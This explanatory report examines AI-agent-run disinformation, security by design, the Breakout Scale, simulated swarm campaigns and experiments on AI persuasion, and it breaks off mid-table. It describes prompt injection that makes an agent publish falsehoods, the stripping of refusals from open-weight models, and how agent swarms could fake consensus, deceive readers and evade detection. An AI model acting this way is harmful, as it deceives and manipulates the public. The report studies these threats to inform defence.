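# Disinformation from AI Agents and the Case for Security by Design

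## What agent-run disinformation is and what security by design means

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive. Large disinformation campaigns used to need people to write the stories, run the accounts that posted them and notice which ones caught on. AI agents can now do much of that work. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and memory that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. Security by design is a software industry principle that companies should build protection against misuse and attack into their products from the start and by default, rather than leave it to users.

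### Disinformation, influence operations and agents

*The Role of AI Agents for Online Information Disorders* (Pierri, 2025) uses intent to distinguish disinformation from misinformation, which is false content that people pass on without meaning to deceive anyone. The same false claim about a vaccine can be disinformation when a hired account posts it and misinformation when a worried parent shares it, so a filter that examines only the text cannot tell the two apart.

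An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Such operations often use disinformation, but they can also use true material. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) recounts how Russian military intelligence stole thousands of emails from the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the US Democratic Party, and released these genuine emails in 2016 through an invented activist. Partly because operations can use true material, *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (EEAS, 2021), from the European Union's diplomatic service, prefers the term in its title to "disinformation" when foreign actors are involved. Its list of manipulative behaviour includes false claims, fake accounts, fake websites, forged letters and the harassment of critics. Social media companies use a narrower term, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, for accounts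 that work together while misleading others about who runs them.

Researchers disagree about what counts as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a working definition with four criteria to select 30 widely used products. The system must be autonomous, doing most of a task on its own and turning to a person for critical decisions. It must handle complex goals, which in practice meant using tools at least three times without step-by-step instructions. It must be able to act on its environment by changing things on a computer, not just converse. And it must be general enough to cope with vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks.

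A language model only produces text. Rescorla (2026) explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that a surrounding program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. When the model's output names a tool in a set format, the program runs that tool and feeds the result back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. A mistake that would only produce a bad sentence in a chatbot can therefore lead to an action in an agent.

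Suppose someone wants the people of a town to believe, falsely, that the council is about to close the hospital. A chatbot can write him a post, but he still has to open an account, publish the post, read the replies and come back for another version. With an agent, he states the aim once and connects the agent to a browser and an account. The agent drafts and publishes the post, collects the replies and writes the next post to answer the most common objection. It keeps notes so that it can continue the campaign in the next day's session. According to Staufer and colleagues, a chatbot's output usually does harm when a person acts on it, whereas an agent can do harm directly. Older social media bots also posted without help, but they followed fixed rules. Rickli and Knappe, in *How AI-era disinformation targets both human and machine cognition*, expect agents to adapt every stage of a campaign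 once someone has set the goal. Researchers use the term "AI swarm" for many agents with lasting identities and a shared goal.

"Agent-run" is a matter of degree, and real campaigns fall somewhere between the chatbot and the fully independent agent. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers influence operations that the company found on its Claude models. In several, human editors remained in charge and Claude worked as a writer or sub-editor. But the company also found operators who reused files of standing instructions almost word for word across hundreds of sessions.

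### Where security by design comes from

For decades software companies shipped products first and fixed flaws as people found them, and each customer had to install the fixes at their own expense. In April 2023 ten agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), called for an end to that cycle in CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), which urged manufacturers to ship only products that are secure by design and by default. CISA staff tied the effort to the US National Cybersecurity Strategy, which had just stated that "end users bear too great a burden for mitigating cyber risks."

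The agencies called a product secure by design if its maker has built it to give reasonable protection against intruders who try to reach the customer's devices, data and connected systems. The maker must identify the likely threats before development begins and plan the product around them. The agencies called a product secure by default if it resists common attacks out of the box, at no extra charge and with no work by the customer. They compared these default protections to the seatbelts in every new car. Customers may still loosen the settings, but the product should make clear that doing so increases their risk.

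Security by design is based on three principles. The burden of security should not fall on the customer alone. Manufacturers should be open about the flaws they find and publish complete records of them. Senior executives should treat security as a business goal, since they decide what gets money and time.

The guidance's recommendation to use parameterised queries shows security by design at its best. These queries prevent SQL injection, an attack in which an intruder types a database command into a form meant for something harmless, such as a name, and the database runs it. They are a way of writing the program that keeps typed text separate from commands, which protects every customer at once instead of relying on each to watch for the attack. The agencies expected even well-designed products to have vulnerabilities, and recommended several layers of defence so that one failure would not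 open the whole system. CISA (2026) and five partner agencies have since issued guidance on AI agents in particular.

### Three cases, and an unequal fit

How much of this carries over to disinformation depends on who runs the agent and on whose computers.

Some deceivers use a hosted model, one that runs on its maker's servers. Every request passes through the maker's systems. The maker can train the model to refuse, filter what goes in and comes out, and close the account. Anthropic points out that a social media site usually sees an operation once the content is circulating, while a model's maker may see it during the planning. Rescorla nonetheless rates these safeguards as only modestly effective, with attackers and defenders in a continuing arms race. Disinformation is especially hard to stop because neither the request nor the result need look wrong. A local reporter might ask for the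 same three paragraphs on a hospital closure as a deceiver, and the harm comes from presenting them as true when they are not.

A deceiver can avoid these safeguards by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and change. He can leave out the filters and retrain the model to undo its refusals, with little loss of ability. Rescorla notes that versions without refusals are already widely available. The maker also cannot recall a model after release. The deceiver does have to supply his own computing power and accept results slightly behind those of the best closed models, but these are modest drawbacks for a well-funded campaign. Banning someone from a hosted model may therefore stop an amateur, but a professional may just switch to a downloaded one.

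An honest operator, such as a charity or a newspaper, may also have an agent that spreads falsehoods nobody there intended. Sometimes the model is wrong. Pierri observes that language models often produce confident errors, and that ordinary users can spread them without malice. This is misinformation. In other cases, an outsider uses prompt injection, planting text in a web page or email that the agent treats as an instruction. Because the outsider means to deceive, the result is disinformation even though the operator is innocent.

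Only the honest operator resembles the customer CISA and its partners had in mind. Security design normally protects a system's owner from intruders. When a deceiver runs the agent, the owner is the source of the harm, and the person who needs protection is a reader who never bought the product. The seatbelt comparison doesn't fit this case, since few drivers want to remove their own seatbelts. A measure against a deceiving customer is more like a speed limiter, which the driver may badly want to remove and which works only while someone else controls it. The maker of a hosted model has that control, but nobody has it over a model that the deceiver has downloaded.

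Security by design, as practised in software, fits AI agents imperfectly even when the operator is honest. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model receives the user's instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text. Developers mark the boundary between the two, but Rescorla reports that these marks do not reliably prevent prompt injection. He advises assuming that the model will misbehave and restricting what it can do. Such restrictions work well against an agent that deletes files or leaks email, but less well against falsehood, because an agent with permission to publish can publish something untrue without exceeding its permissions.

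In all three cases, if builders and platforms do nothing, readers have to sort true from false themselves.

### Four places for a measure

A protective measure can sit in any of four places:

- Model: training and filters that stop a language model from producing deceptive material.
- Agent: limits on the tools an agent can use and on what it can publish without a person's approval.
- Account: checks on who or what is behind an account, and detection of accounts that act together.
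- Content: marks or signed records that give an item provenance, meaning verifiable information about where it came from and how someone made it.

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) developed a forerunner of this list in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. They started from what a propagandist needs: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the output, and an audience that will believe it. They treated each need as a stage at which someone could intervene. Because they were writing about text generators, they did not include a separate stage for the agent. Their last stage, belief formation, relies on measures such as media literacy campaigns. These may be worthwhile, but they leave the audience to protect itself, an arrangement that security by design is meant to replace.

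Safeguards in the model and the agent constrain deceivers only while they use the software as supplied. With an open-weight model, they can remove both sets of safeguards. Checks on accounts still apply whichever model they use, because they need accounts to reach people on a social platform. Deceivers can avoid the marks that some AI systems add to their output by using a system that adds none, but they can't stop a news agency from signing its genuine photographs. Partly for this reason, Rescorla thinks recording the provenance of authentic material is the most practical approach to AI-generated disinformation.

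### The Breakout Scale

To judge whether any of these measures matters, researchers need to know how much an operation achieved, which is hard to find out. Nimmo gives an example from May 2016, when the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts from St Petersburg, secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston. An invitation to one encouraged people to bring firearms. Fewer than a dozen protesters came, about 60 people turned out against them, and nobody was hurt. Without knowing what the organisers wanted, Nimmo could not call this a success or a failure. Investigators also tend to find an operation midway and can seldom measure an audience's opinions before and after it.

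In work published by the Brookings Institution, a US research institute, Nimmo proposed measuring spread instead. An investigator identifies where the operators first planted a message and then looks for breakouts, the moments when it spreads to a new community, to another platform or beyond social media. The resulting scale has six categories.

| Category | What qualifies | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
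| One | One platform, no spread beyond the first community | A Polish Twitter campaign in 2017: 15,000 tweets in minutes, nothing within hours |
| Two | Spread between communities on one platform, or presence on several platforms with no spread | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| Three | Several platforms, with spread on several of them | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the press reported it |
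| Four | Mainstream media carry the content | A *Los Angeles Times* article containing tweets from two Internet Research Agency accounts |
| Five | A celebrity or prominent politician repeats it | The musician Roger Waters calling Syria's White Helmets rescue group fake |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The 2016 Democratic emails, which led to senior resignations |

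A rating describes an operation at one moment and can fall as well as rise. The Internet Research Agency reached Category Six in 2016, but by October 2019 it was active on a single platform with limited breakout. A high category does not prove influence. The Houston rallies count as Category Six because of the call to bring weapons, even though very few people attended. The rating does not depend on who started a story or why, so an investigator can also apply the scale to errors made by an honest operator's agent.

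Anthropic now rates the operations it finds this way, and so does OpenAI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* put one network at Category Two because most of its many comments, across several platforms, drew little or no engagement. Volume alone doesn't raise the rating, so a thousand fake accounts talking to one another still score low, which makes the rating useful when agents can easily produce posts in bulk.

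The scale is weaker at measuring operations that do not seek a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes a framework to cover what the scale misses, including conversations between one person and one AI system and slow efforts to join a community. The objection seems right, because an agent that spent months winning the trust of forty people in a single online group, and changed how they voted, would still be in Category One.

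## Theory and simulation of campaigns run by many agents

An agent that works patiently inside one small group scores very low on the Breakout Scale. Researchers who warn of AI swarms imagine thousands of such agents, each embedded in a different group and all working toward the same goal. Nobody has yet clearly documented a fully autonomous swarm running an influence operation at scale, so the case for expecting one rests on argument and simulation.

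### What makes a swarm

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, set out the argument in the journal *Science*. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

- keeps persistent identities and memory;
- coordinates towards shared objectives while varying its tone and content;
- adapts in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's replies;
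- needs minimal human oversight;
- can work across several platforms.

Investigators caught older bot networks by looking for accounts whose behaviour was too similar to be a coincidence. To spread a false story about a hospital closure, such a network would post the same slogan a thousand times. A swarm of AI agents could instead pose as a retired nurse in a gardening group, an anxious father in a school group and a doubter in the local news comments who is gradually persuaded, each writing in different words.

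Schroeder and colleagues think five technical advances make campaigns run by many agents possible. Agents can adjust to local conditions and check in with a central node only occasionally, so a single operator could run thousands of personas without directing every post. They can map a social network and choose which communities to join. They can use realistic faces, local slang and irregular posting hours to evade detectors that rely on synchronized activity. They can test many versions of a message, keep the one that gets the best response and repeat this faster than a human team could. Because they work around the clock, they can stay in a community for a long time and gradually shift its conversation.

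A campaign can have some of these features and lack others. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a later paper on the risks for Africa, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) offer a graded version of the definition. The lowest level is ordinary propaganda that people write with AI help. The next is networks of fake personas under central management, followed by groups of agents that divide up the work and adapt together. The highest level, which the paper treats as speculative, is swarms that revise their own goals. The researchers expect mixed operations to arrive before fully autonomous ones. In these, people would supply local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms, while AI would supply volume, translation and many variations on a message.

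### False consensus and other routes to harm

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues put the danger of false consensus first. People decide what to believe partly by looking at what others seem to believe. A swarm can plant the same claim in separate communities and have its own accounts like the posts, so that a minority view, or one that nobody holds, looks like common opinion. The apparent agreement is more convincing if the communities usually disagree.

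This might work even on a sensible reader. Suppose she starts out thinking that the odds of the hospital closing are 1 to 10. She then hears of the closure from five people, and each report is twice as likely if the story is true as if it is false. If the five are independent, the odds double five times, to 32 to 10, and she should think the closure more likely than not. If all five are repeating one source, the odds should double only once, to 2 to 10. If that source is a deceiver who would tell the story either way, the odds should not change. A reader who mistakes one deceiver for five independent sources can therefore reason soundly and still be misled. Schroeder and colleagues make the same point about the "wisdom of crowds", arguing that a crowd's average judgement can beat an expert's only when its members judge independently.

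A swarm could also do harm in several ways that don't require anyone to adopt a particular false belief. Thousands of personas could harass a journalist or a candidate until she withdraws from public life, and the abuse would look spontaneous. Readers who suspect that much of what they see is fake may retreat into private groups, or trust only celebrities and verified accounts, which leaves ordinary people with less of a voice. A swarm could try to mobilise some voters and discourage others, or quietly spread doubts about courts and electoral commissions until a postponed election seemed reasonable. It could also fill the web with text for later models to learn from.

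Schroeder and colleagues separate documented trends from projections, and most of the documented trends concern parts of a swarm. AI tools have helped propagandists produce more without losing credibility. Language models have changed firmly held beliefs in laboratory settings. Deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video) appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The harms from complete swarms are projections, which Schroeder and colleagues call "conditional claims". These harms are most likely where platforms reward engagement over authenticity, and weaker where people move to smaller communities or rely more on verified news outlets. Platforms also have a commercial reason to step in before fake accounts drive users away, although Schroeder and colleagues expect them to aim for a tolerable level of fakery rather than none.

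### A model with four factors

The warning combines claims about how many accounts a swarm can run, how long they last, whom they reach and whether they persuade. A simple model separates these:

People swayed = accounts × share that survive removal × real people reached per surviving account × share of those reached who change their view

Take some purely illustrative numbers. An operator opens 1,000 accounts and the platform removes half of them. Each of the remaining 500 reaches 80 real people, which makes 40,000, and 2% of those change their minds:

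1,000 × 0.5 × 80 × 0.02 = 800

Now suppose the operator opens ten times as many accounts, 10,000, but they mostly talk to one another and reach only one real person for every hundred accounts that survive. The campaign then sways 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 1 person. If the accounts reached no real people, the campaign would sway nobody, however many accounts the operator opened.

Defences act on different factors:

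| Factor | How agents might raise it | Defences that might lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | One operator can run thousands of personas | Refusals and bans by makers of hosted models; approval before an agent publishes; checks on new accounts |
| Share that survive removal | Varied wording and irregular hours hide the coordination | Detection of accounts that act together |
| Real people reached per surviving account | Agents pick receptive communities and stay in them | Ranking rules that ignore fake likes and shares |
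| Share who change their view | Tailored messages and apparent agreement among strangers | Provenance records, labels on suspect posts and warnings about common tricks |

Because the factors multiply, the effects of partial defences multiply too. If a platform halved both the survival rate and the reach in the first example, the operator would sway 200 people instead of 800. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues likewise want technical defences to make manipulation costlier and riskier, since they do not expect to prevent it altogether.

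The model is crude, mainly because it assumes that every account reaches different people. This matters for false consensus, since a claim seems widespread only when the same reader meets it from several personas. A swarm can therefore either spread its accounts out to reach more people or concentrate them on fewer people in the hope of persuading a larger share. The model also leaves out real people who pass the claim on, as well as harassment and general distrust, which can do damage without changing anyone's view of the claim.

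### Is attention the bottleneck?

Many early warnings about generative AI concerned how much misinformation it could produce. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) replied in *Misinformation reloaded?* that demand limits how much misinformation people consume far more than supply does. False stories were already easy to make and find, and most went unnoticed. The average internet user saw very little misinformation. A small, very active group consumed most of it, and its members differed from other users in their strong partisanship or low trust in institutions, not in their access to misinformation. More supply would matter only if many people wanted falsehoods they could not already find, and AI does not give people more time to read.

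The same article argues that better-made falsehoods are unlikely to change much, because most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets, which AI can also help. It cites an estimate that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it raised the appeal of reliable content before misinformation gained the advantage. It also argues that the expensive part of personal targeting is getting a message in front of someone, which text generators do little to make cheaper. In the four-factor model, this amounts to a claim that reach stays low however many accounts an operator adds.

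Goldstein and colleagues took the threat from language models seriously but accepted part of this. They wrote that cutting the supply of misleading information is only a partial solution if demand for it stays the same. People may share disinformation because it entertains them or raises their standing in their political group, and a model's refusal to write it does not remove those motives.

After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the large effects others had predicted from generative AI had not appeared, and that older influences, such as politicians' willingness to lie, had mattered much more. They also considered whether a message might work through long repetition, citing an experiment in which about 1.7 million voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. Laboratory studies do find that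 people are more inclined to believe claims they have heard before, but the effect vanishes when they distrust the source. That finding can also support concern about swarms, because their personas spend months trying to become sources that people trust, whereas an advertisement obviously comes from a campaign.

The attention argument draws mostly on wealthy democracies with competitive media, as Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge. Elsewhere, a swarm could reach fewer people but with greater consequences. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues report that 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, against 74% worldwide, and that radio was the most common news source across 38 African countries. A swarm could not reach most people there directly. But those online include many of the journalists, officials and religious leaders whose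 views feed radio programmes and local conversation. A rumour that reached them could spread by word of mouth, leaving few clues to its origin and with no correction following it. The four-factor model does not account for this influence, because it gives a radio presenter the same weight as any other reader.

### The Russian Twitter campaign of 2016

Arguments about attention are easier to judge against a real campaign, and the best-measured one predates language models. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, the company behind the two Houston rallies, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 US Twitter users several times during the election year and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds. This let them compare each person's views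 early in the election campaign with their views just before the vote.

An estimated 32 million Americans had at least one post from the Russian campaign in their feeds in the eight months before the election, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of all exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the final month, the average user's feed contained about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Self-described strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many of the Russian posts as Democrats or independents did. Since the campaign favoured Donald Trump, its posts mostly reached people who already supported him.

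Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight policy issues, their ideology, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. Because a small study can miss a real effect, they also tested how large an effect their data could rule out. For 17 of 18 measures of attitudes and polarisation, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. Their estimate for voting was a change of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him.

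These results support the sceptics, although "bottleneck" is not quite the right word, because the campaign did reach millions of people. Most of them saw very little of it, and those who saw a lot already largely agreed with it. The number of accounts hardly mattered either, since 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the content that appeared in people's feeds. Most exposure came through retweets by ordinary users, so the campaign's success depended on real people choosing to share its posts.

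The study has limits that are relevant to swarms. It was observational, so it cannot prove that the posts had no effect, and people may not have read every post in their feeds. It covered only Twitter and did not examine the leak of stolen Democratic emails. It also could not measure the effect of the long public argument about Russian interference, which may have damaged trust in elections more than the tweets did.

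### What agents might change

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues also cite the 2016 campaign, but they think it shows the limits of human operators, who are expensive, work slowly and can try only a limited number of versions of a message. Agents could choose better targets than committed Republicans, stay in a community after an election ends, and drop whatever was not working. None of these improvements depends on producing more text, so the objection about supply does not apply to them. However, the survey data do not show that cost and slowness were what held the Russian campaign back. Political persuasion may simply be hard, in which case faster operators would also fail.

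A swarm's ability to adapt also depends on its reach. Schroeder and colleagues imagine a swarm running millions of small tests to find the most effective wording, given enough feedback, but that feedback has to come from real people. Suppose one version of a message persuades 2% of readers and another persuades 3%. A conventional statistical test would need nearly 4,000 readers for each version to tell them apart reliably, so the swarm in the earlier example, with its 40,000 readers, could make about five such comparisons. Larger differences take fewer readers to detect. Likes and replies are more plentiful than changed minds, but a message can be popular without persuading anybody.

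The sceptics have more trouble dismissing persistence, because a familiar member of a small group already has the others' attention, while a stranger's post has to compete with everything else in a feed. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned the possibility that chatbots might form relationships with many people and then feed them falsehoods, but set it aside as "entirely speculative". Their argument is strong against the idea that cheap text alone will transform influence operations. It does not address agents that befriend people first, which is the kind of campaign the swarm theorists now have in mind. The disagreement therefore depends on how many real people an agent can befriend before someone notices and how much those people's views then change, neither of which anyone has measured. In October 2026, *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) still treated the effect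 of AI-assisted campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

### Simulated campaigns

Researchers cannot ethically release a swarm of AI agents on the public to study it, so some have built artificial social networks and filled them with language models. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether agents with a common goal would learn to work together. The simulated network resembled Twitter and had 50 agents, all running on the same open-weight model. Ten were campaigners, instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter accounts, and half of these users leaned towards the campaign's side.

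The researchers compared three conditions. One gave the campaigners only their goal, and another also told them who their teammates were. In the most organised condition, the campaigners reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed tactics, which a separate agent combined into a shared plan. The researchers ran each condition three times, for 50 rounds each time.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared planning |
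|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaigners' re-shares that went to teammates | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Share of campaigners' comments that went to teammates | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Similarity of campaigners' posts (ordinary users: 0.61 to 0.63) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

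Orlando and colleagues emphasise that agents who only knew who their teammates were coordinated nearly as much as agents who planned together. If that holds more widely, investigators could not count on finding a chain of command or a record of orders. The evidence is weaker than it first appears. The researchers write that they gave the agents no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but their appendix describes the prompt that named the teammates as adding "explicit instructions for coordination", so some of the teamwork may have come from following instructions. Even agents who knew only their goal sent 82% of their re-shares to teammates, compared with about 18% expected if they had chosen accounts at random. A shared hashtag and a shared aim were apparently enough for them to find each other.

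Better organisation among the campaigners had a modest effect on the wider network. Ordinary users re-shared campaign posts more often, but they did not comment more often, and the audience did not become more diverse. Most of the new coordination consisted of campaigners amplifying one another. Their posts were much more alike than those of ordinary users, and they re-shared the same material far more often. Existing detectors are built to find both patterns, whereas the swarm that Schroeder and colleagues describe varies its wording to avoid detection. The experiment did not test whether agents could hide their coordination if told to.

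With so few agents, one hashtag and three runs per condition, small differences between the columns should not be given much weight. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger simulation. Several of them, including Schroeder, also wrote the *Science* article, so the simulation continues the same research programme and is not an independent check on it. They built a network of 10,000 simulated civilians and added 1,000 campaign accounts, with a manager agent that reviewed progress and gave the accounts private guidance. The campaign had ten phases, from studying the population to evaluating the results. For comparison, they ran the same network without the campaign accounts or the manager, and repeated each pairing 13 times.

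One campaign tried to raise both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and another tried to lower trust in public institutions. Trust in Russia rose by 0.130 points on a scale from 0 to 10, support for eating insects rose by 0.132, and trust in institutions fell by 0.336. These figures exclude any change that occurred without a campaign, and all three are statistically significant. About half of the civilians had a recorded interaction with a campaign account.

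To interpret these numbers, one has to know how a simulated civilian changes her mind. When she encounters a post, a language model acting as judge rates its relevance, its direction, how persuasive it is and how confident the judge is in its reading. A formula then moves her opinion by

persuasiveness × trust in the source × her personal weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × judge's confidence

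The repetition weight shrinks each time a civilian sees the same post again, down to a set minimum. Olejnik and colleagues based this formula on psychological research and fixed it before the simulation began. A relevant post that the judge finds persuasive will therefore move any civilian who gives its source some trust, unless she is already at the end of the scale. The campaign's success depends on that assumption. Doubling the update rate would roughly double each movement, even if the agents were no more skilled. Trust in institutions fell by a larger amount partly because about 90% of the exposures in that campaign changed a civilian's score, compared with roughly 30% in the other.

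Olejnik and colleagues say that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion, that the judge's ratings are not ground truth, and that another model might behave differently. Another limitation is that their simulation had one campaign account for every ten civilians. At that ratio, a campaign aimed at the roughly 51 million Americans who used Twitter in 2016 would have needed about five million accounts. The study does provide a record linking each shift in opinion to the posts behind it, so other researchers can change an assumption and see how much the results depend on it.

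The central idea of false consensus is that many voices persuade better than one. Neither simulation tested this idea in isolation. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests* came closer. In this 2026 simulation, agents with assigned personas wrote short posts, voted on one another's posts and saw the results in later rounds. When the researchers held exposure equal, messages from multiple sources had no reliable advantage. That counts against the idea for language models, but the researchers limit their conclusions to the agents they tested, and people may respond to apparent agreement quite differently.

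### A seven-day campaign with an uncertain audience

*Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a report from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, seems to go further than simulation. It describes a system of specialised agents that share a memory and work under a central coordinator in five phases. One agent looks for receptive communities, another invents personas, a third writes the content, a fourth publishes it and a fifth measures the response. The results guide the next round.

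The report then describes a seven-day campaign of false claims about heart medication, aimed at an online forum for people with health anxiety. In the first days, the system chose the forum and created five personas with different roles, including an apparent insider, a frightened patient and a sceptic whose objections the others could answer. The sceptic shows how a swarm could stage a debate as well as agreement. The system then spread the story to other platforms. When emotional posts did better than analytical ones, it wrote more emotional posts, and it also wrote replies to fact-checkers.

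According to the report, the campaign had reached more than 85,000 users by the seventh day and had spread without help to at least 15 other communities. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia also report that 347 "authentic users" repeated the campaign's claims and that searches for natural heart supplements rose 35% among the target groups. They present this as a demonstrated capability that measurably changed behaviour.

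They never make clear whether those users were real. They call the account a walkthrough that "illustrates" how the system works, yet they describe its results as things that happened. They give no dates for the campaign and do not explain how they identified authentic users or what they measured the rise in searches against. If the campaign was live, it exposed anxious people to false medical claims, and the report mentions neither consent nor an ethical review. *The Imperative for a Coordinated Defense*, from the centre's commercial partner Enkrypt AI, does not settle the matter. It describes the project as having "examined" how such systems could work, and lists more than 350 "organic narrative adoptions" where the report has 347.

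The walkthrough is good evidence that specialists can specify such a system in detail and that they believe available tools are enough to build it. The audience figures cannot support any estimate of reach or persuasion, so they do not belong in the four-factor model. Even if taken at face value, they would show less than the report suggests, because the 347 users are about 0.4% of those reached and someone who repeats a claim may already have believed it.

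### What simulated users leave out

Sceptics mainly argue that real people ignore most of what they are shown. A person can scroll past a post or close the app, but a language model processes all the text it receives. In Orlando and colleagues' simulated network, each agent received up to 100 recommended posts a round. *IO Factory* distinguishes posts that are visible from posts that a civilian encounters, but its designers also wrote the rules for when an encounter occurs. Such simulations cannot test whether attention is the main limit on a campaign's influence, because their designers set how much attention is available.

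Real readers also know things that aren't in any feed. Someone who hears that the hospital is closing may have a sister who works there, remember last year's false alarm, or distrust the neighbour who told them. Forty agents running on one model, by contrast, share the same training and many of the same habits, however different their assigned personalities. When the campaigners run on that model too, the model is in effect writing messages for itself, and a phrase that spreads quickly among its copies may not appeal to people.

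Simulations are more reliable for studying the campaigners. They can show whether agents coordinate without orders and what traces this leaves, and Schroeder, Cha and colleagues recommend them for testing detectors before a real swarm appears. But a detector trained on simulated swarms may learn the quirks of one model. Comparing the simulation with real data would help. *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation of crisis discussions on the messaging service Telegram, criticises an earlier project for showing that its agents produced plausible conversations without checking them against the platform it imitated. It proposes a calibrated simulation as a better test for detectors. Calibration against posts and shares can make simulated users behave more like real ones, but those records do not contain people's beliefs, so researchers have to ask the people who read a message to learn whether it changes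 minds.

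## Experiments on whether AI messages change minds

Most experiments that question readers directly follow one pattern. A participant rates her agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chats with a language model instructed to argue for one side, and then rates the statement again. Researchers randomly assign other participants to a neutral chat or no chat. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. A 10-point difference could mean that everyone moved by 10 points or that a few people moved much further, so it does not show what share of readers changed their minds.

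### Conversations about politics

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Averaged across models and instructions, the AI moved people's views by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that an AI with every setting chosen for persuasion would move views by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

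Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation persuaded people more than a fixed text. People who chatted with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved 41% further towards its view than those who read a 200-word message from it. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues saw the gap with both models they tested this way, so it is probably real. Fixed texts still have some effect, which matters for a swarm because many people would see its posts without ever replying to one. In three experiments with 4,829 participants, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-written messages shifted views even on assault weapons and carbon taxes.

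Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, but training aimed at persuasion could matter more. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen draft replies would persuade the reader most, and sent only that reply. This raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. A deceiver who runs a downloaded model is therefore not limited to weak persuasion. Copying the method would take some effort, though, because the predictor was a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations with research participants.

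Chatbots change people's minds less about candidates than about policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to chat with a model that favoured one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US election, and later did the same in Canada and Poland. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both projects, put the US effect at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was larger among people who opposed the model's candidate than among existing supporters. It reached double digits in a Massachusetts test on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where voters presumably had weaker prior views. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the US result was "not a huge effect", though larger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

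### Newer models against human persuaders

Two projects from 2026 compared later models with the human persuasion they might replace. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from four companies against real campaign advertisements. Every model it compared with an immigration advertisement was more persuasive than the advertisement. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical chat had seven turns and more than 600 words from the model.

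*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against stronger human persuaders. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. The models also out-persuaded professional fundraisers, including at raising money. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a chat with a fundraiser raised the average gift by about 7 pence and a chat with AI raised it by 21.

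| Study | Participants | Comparison | Effect straight afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | No persuasive chat | 9.4 points on average | 36% to 42% after a month, for GPT-4o |
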